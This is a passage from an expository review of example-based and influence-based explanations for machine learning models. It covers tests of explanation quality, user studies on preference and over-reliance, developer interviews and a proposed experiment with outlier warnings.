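- The randomization test ranks the training examples for a query twice, once with the trained model and once with a model whose weights are random. If the rankings are similar, the score largely ignores what the model has learned.
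- The same-class test checks whether the top-ranked example has the label that the model predicts for the query.
- The subclass test randomly merges the original classes into two large ones and trains a model on the merged labels. It then checks whether the top-ranked example comes from the query's original class. If cats and trucks are both labelled A, the explanation for a cat should still be a cat.

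The experiments used six data sets of images, text and tables, with 500 queries in each of ten repetitions. The table shows the average share of queries that passed the class tests for ten of the 14 scores. The Fisher kernel resembles an influence function but replaces the Hessian with another matrix.

| Score | Passed randomization test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | No | 0.615 | 0.644 |
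| Distance between last-layer features | Yes | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine of last-layer features | Yes | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of features from all layers | No | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Inner product of last-layer features | No | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence functions | Yes | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| RelatIF | Yes | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Fisher kernel | Yes | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Inner product of gradients | Yes | 0.701 | 0.403 |
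| Cosine of gradients | Yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients, the only score that did well on all three tests. But its near-perfect result on the same-class test follows largely from the formula. At the last layer, the cosine of two gradients is the cosine of the feature vectors times the cosine of the prediction errors. Suppose a model gives a query probabilities of 0.8 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.1 for truck. With "cat" as the label, the error is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). A training cat with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an error pointing in the same direction, so the cosine of the errors is 1. For a training dog with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the cosine is −0.5. If the dog's features are at all similar to the query's, its score is negative, and more similar features lower it further.

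The tests are also easy to pass without explaining anything. Picking a random training example with the predicted label would pass the same-class test every time, and random rankings would pass the randomization test. Random picking would fail only the subclass test, where it would match the query's original class about a fifth of the time if ten classes were merged evenly into two. Even on that test, distance between raw inputs, which doesn't use the model, did slightly better than distance between the last layer's features.

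A more serious objection is that the same-class test uses the predicted label even when the prediction is wrong. If a model mistakes a dog for a cat, the test requires the explanation to be a training example of a cat, which would make the wrong prediction look right. A training example of a dog that closely resembles the query would fail, although it might alert the user to the mistake.

Hanawa and colleagues defend the requirement by pointing out that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make errors, so an explanation that seems illogical could lead them to reject correct predictions. This is a good defence when the prediction is correct, but users should reject a wrong one. The subclass test avoids this problem by using only correct predictions, so it can't show whether an explanation helps people find errors. Hanawa and colleagues describe the tests as minimal requirements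 for explanations by similarity. When influence functions fail them, there is often a good reason. For example, photographs of dogs helped Koh and Liang's network recognise fish.

### Which explanations people prefer

Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, tested two kinds of example-based explanation with 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. "Normative" explanations showed training drawings of the object the user had meant to draw, while "comparative" ones showed similar drawings of other objects. When the network failed to recognise a drawing, users who saw normative examples felt that they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples didn't always improve users' opinions of the system, possibly because they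 sometimes revealed the network's limitations.

A higher opinion of a system that has just failed isn't clearly a good result. The comparative examples may have taught users more by showing which drawings the network confused with theirs, but we can't tell from how well users felt they understood.

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, asked 455 people to choose between two explanations of the same prediction and collected 4,970 choices. Participants did not need machine-learning expertise. The explanations came from six methods. One showed the nearest training examples, measured by cosine similarity between features from the last convolutional layer. The other five marked the important parts of the input or gave a rule. The table shows how often participants chose a method when it was one of the two options, so 50 percent means no overall preference.

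| Input | Nearest examples | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 89.6% | 50.8% |
| Spoken words | 70.9% | 48.1% |
| Heartbeat recordings | 84.8% | 42.0% |
| Short texts | 43.7% | 70.4% |

For text, people preferred LIME, which highlights the words that count for or against the predicted sentiment. Jeyakumar and colleagues note that the nearest texts often seemed unrelated to the query. They also warn that the results show which methods appeal to non-experts, not which are better.

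That warning applies to the heartbeat results, because the researchers expected few participants to understand the recordings and so supplied the correct label in that questionnaire's attention checks. People who can't judge a diagnosis can still see that two curves look alike, and they may prefer examples for that reason. Showing real medical examples could also expose other patients' data, a privacy problem that heatmaps largely avoid.

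### Using examples to check predictions

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, measured whether explanations help people spot errors. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, an image classifier's label and its confidence, and had to decide whether the label was correct. One group saw only this, another also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class, and three more groups also saw different kinds of heatmap. One of these heatmaps, the salient-object map, highlighted the most prominent object without using the classifier.

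The table gives the average accuracy of participants' decisions, in percent, on ImageNet and on a harder set of photographs of dog breeds.

| Information shown | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal-perturbation heatmap | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Salient-object heatmap | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three nearest images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

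Nearest images helped most on ImageNet. Before every question, all participants saw three random training images that the classifier had confidently placed in the predicted class. Since everyone had these typical examples, the gain came from adding images chosen for their similarity to the query.

The neighbours always came from the predicted class, but they often exposed errors. For instance, when the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. An explanation that passes the same-class test can therefore still reveal a mistake if the user can see the mismatch.

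With dog breeds, the neighbours tended to show a breed almost identical to the correct one, and users often couldn't see the difference. Participants who saw the neighbours did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence. This was most noticeable on adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail. On these images, explanations tended to make participants agree with wrong labels, a mistake known as over-reliance.

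But on dogs, participants shown the nearest images did better than the others when Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how common each kind is in the full data set. They reached 82.88 percent accuracy, compared with 81.14 percent for an automatic rule that accepted every label above a confidence threshold. Participants shown heatmaps or confidence alone did worse than the rule.

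The two results probably differ because explanations generally made people accept more labels, and only about a third of the labels in the main test were correct. Suppose someone accepts 80 percent of correct labels and 40 percent of wrong ones, and examples raise both rates by 10 percentage points. If a third of the labels are correct, the person's accuracy falls from 67 to 63 percent. If 80 percent are correct, it rises from 76 to 82 percent, although the person is no better at telling correct labels from wrong ones. Accuracy alone can therefore hide over-reliance, so a study should report separately how often people accept wrong predictions and how often they reject correct ones.

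The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning experts. The six shown nearest images averaged 76.67 percent accuracy and the five shown GradCAM heatmaps averaged 68.00 percent, but groups this small provide only weak evidence. Three standard automatic measures of heatmap quality correlated with people's accuracy at between −0.12 and 0.22. This doesn't show that the tests of Hanawa and colleagues are equally uninformative, but a score that passes them may not help users.

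### Recent studies and medical decisions

Later research is also mixed. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes two experiments from 2023. In one, people predicted incomes. When the AI was correct, those who saw example-based explanations were more accurate than those who had no AI assistance. In the other, on stock trading, people followed the AI's wrong predictions more often with example-based explanations than with explanations based on features or rules, provided the AI's confidence was high.

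*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, counted 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions. Explanations had positive effects in 23 and no significant effect on accuracy in four. The review gives a result for only one example-based study, in which accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent, a small gain that could still matter in a screening programme with many patients.

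Questionnaires are a poor substitute for measuring what people do. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians gave some AI tools lower trust ratings than a standard clinical rule, yet they were more likely to agree with the AI's advice than with the rule's.

An interface can also let users test an explanation. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, by Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, presents one for heartbeat recordings. It shows a recording's nearest neighbours and lets users edit the recording to see how the output changes. Editing can help users see which shared feature mattered, as cropping out the ball did for the photograph labelled "basketball".

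Almost all this evidence concerns examples chosen by similarity. Even *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), which recruited 98 people, compared only two ways of choosing neighbours. Researchers have hardly tested influence-based examples with people, apart from the small survey of volunteers about AIDE. For language models, they have mostly checked influential texts automatically, for instance by counting how many contain a given fact.

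*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) explores a cheaper alternative to human studies, in which language models answer the questions instead of people. One of its prompts contains a prediction about a person in census data and the two nearest training examples. For another task, the researchers compared the models' results with a ranking of explanation types already known from human participants. Agreement on that task would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the models can replace people in studies of influence-based examples, for which there are few human results to compare with.

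### What developers ask for

*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten people who work with machine learning in areas such as health care and human resources. None had heard of training data attribution, the field that includes influence functions. People who only used a model generally had little interest in its training data, whereas developers saw data problems as the main cause of errors. Some developers wanted to see faulty training examples and others wanted examples similar to the query, so the conflict between finding outliers and finding comparable cases is also a difference in what developers want.

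The researchers then gave 31 developers a mock debugging tool with a misclassified bird photograph and a wrong credit decision. Participants chose how many training examples to see, from one to ten, and which change to the data should determine the examples' relevance. They chose ten examples about 64 percent of the time, and nobody chose one or two. Since ten was the maximum, some might have wanted more. Developers said that a group of examples gave them a better overview of the error, provided the group was varied and small enough to inspect.

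Participants had no clear favourite among the changes. They chose to give examples ten times their normal weight 39 percent of the time, to remove them 38 percent of the time and to change their labels 23 percent of the time. Their choices depended on what they thought had gone wrong. Someone who suspected bad data might want to remove it, while someone who thought the data had too few photographs of a bird species would want to add more.

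Which examples matter most can depend on whether they are removed or given more weight. For the query x = 3 in the five-point regression, removing the example at x = 10 changes the prediction by 0.48, the largest effect of the five. Giving that example ten times its normal weight changes the prediction by only 0.04, the smallest effect of the five, because the line already passes close to it. The same increase for the example at x = 4 changes the prediction by 0.77. An explanation based on removal would therefore mislead a developer who plans to collect more data.

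Developers also wanted to know how a change would affect the rest of the model, and some wanted explanations for groups of similar errors instead of one error at a time. These preferences come from a small sample, recruited partly through personal contacts, and an artificial task. Some participants tried every setting and submitted the one that improved performance most, so their choices may be weak evidence of which examples helped them understand the error.

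### Examples with a warning

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who are shown examples over-rely on the model less when they are also warned that the query is unlike the training data. The best available evidence comes from studies that show people the model's confidence.

That evidence is mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing confidence made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, while text explanations hardly changed their reliance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised clinicians' trust by an average of 17.5 percent over the AI's diagnosis alone. But when clinicians saw both the explanations and the AI's confidence, their average trust was almost the same for high-confidence diagnoses (6.95) as for low-confidence ones (6.96). Trust varied far more with whether they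 agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.80 when they didn't.

Training users to look for errors may not help either. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), people debugged an AI system with the help of explanations before relying on its advice. This did not improve their estimates of the system's performance or make their reliance on it more appropriate.

An outlier warning could still work better than a confidence display, because a model can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Researchers could test this by comparing four groups of people, who would see examples, a warning, both or neither. The test would need both normal and novel inputs, because a warning that made people reject every prediction would also reduce over-reliance.

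Users might soon learn to ignore a detector's warnings if most of them are false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 queries are novel, and the detector flags 62 percent of them and 5 percent of the normal ones, as in the better of the two ImageNet results from Sun and colleagues. It would flag 31 novel queries and about 48 normal ones, so about three in five warnings would be false.

A warning based on the same similarities as the examples would also add least when users most need it. Users may notice without a warning when the examples look unlike the query, as with the bee-eater. But if adversarial noise makes the query's features resemble those of the wrong class, the examples may look convincing and the detector may give no warning. A detector that uses different information, such as another layer or a separate model, would have a better chance of catching such cases.
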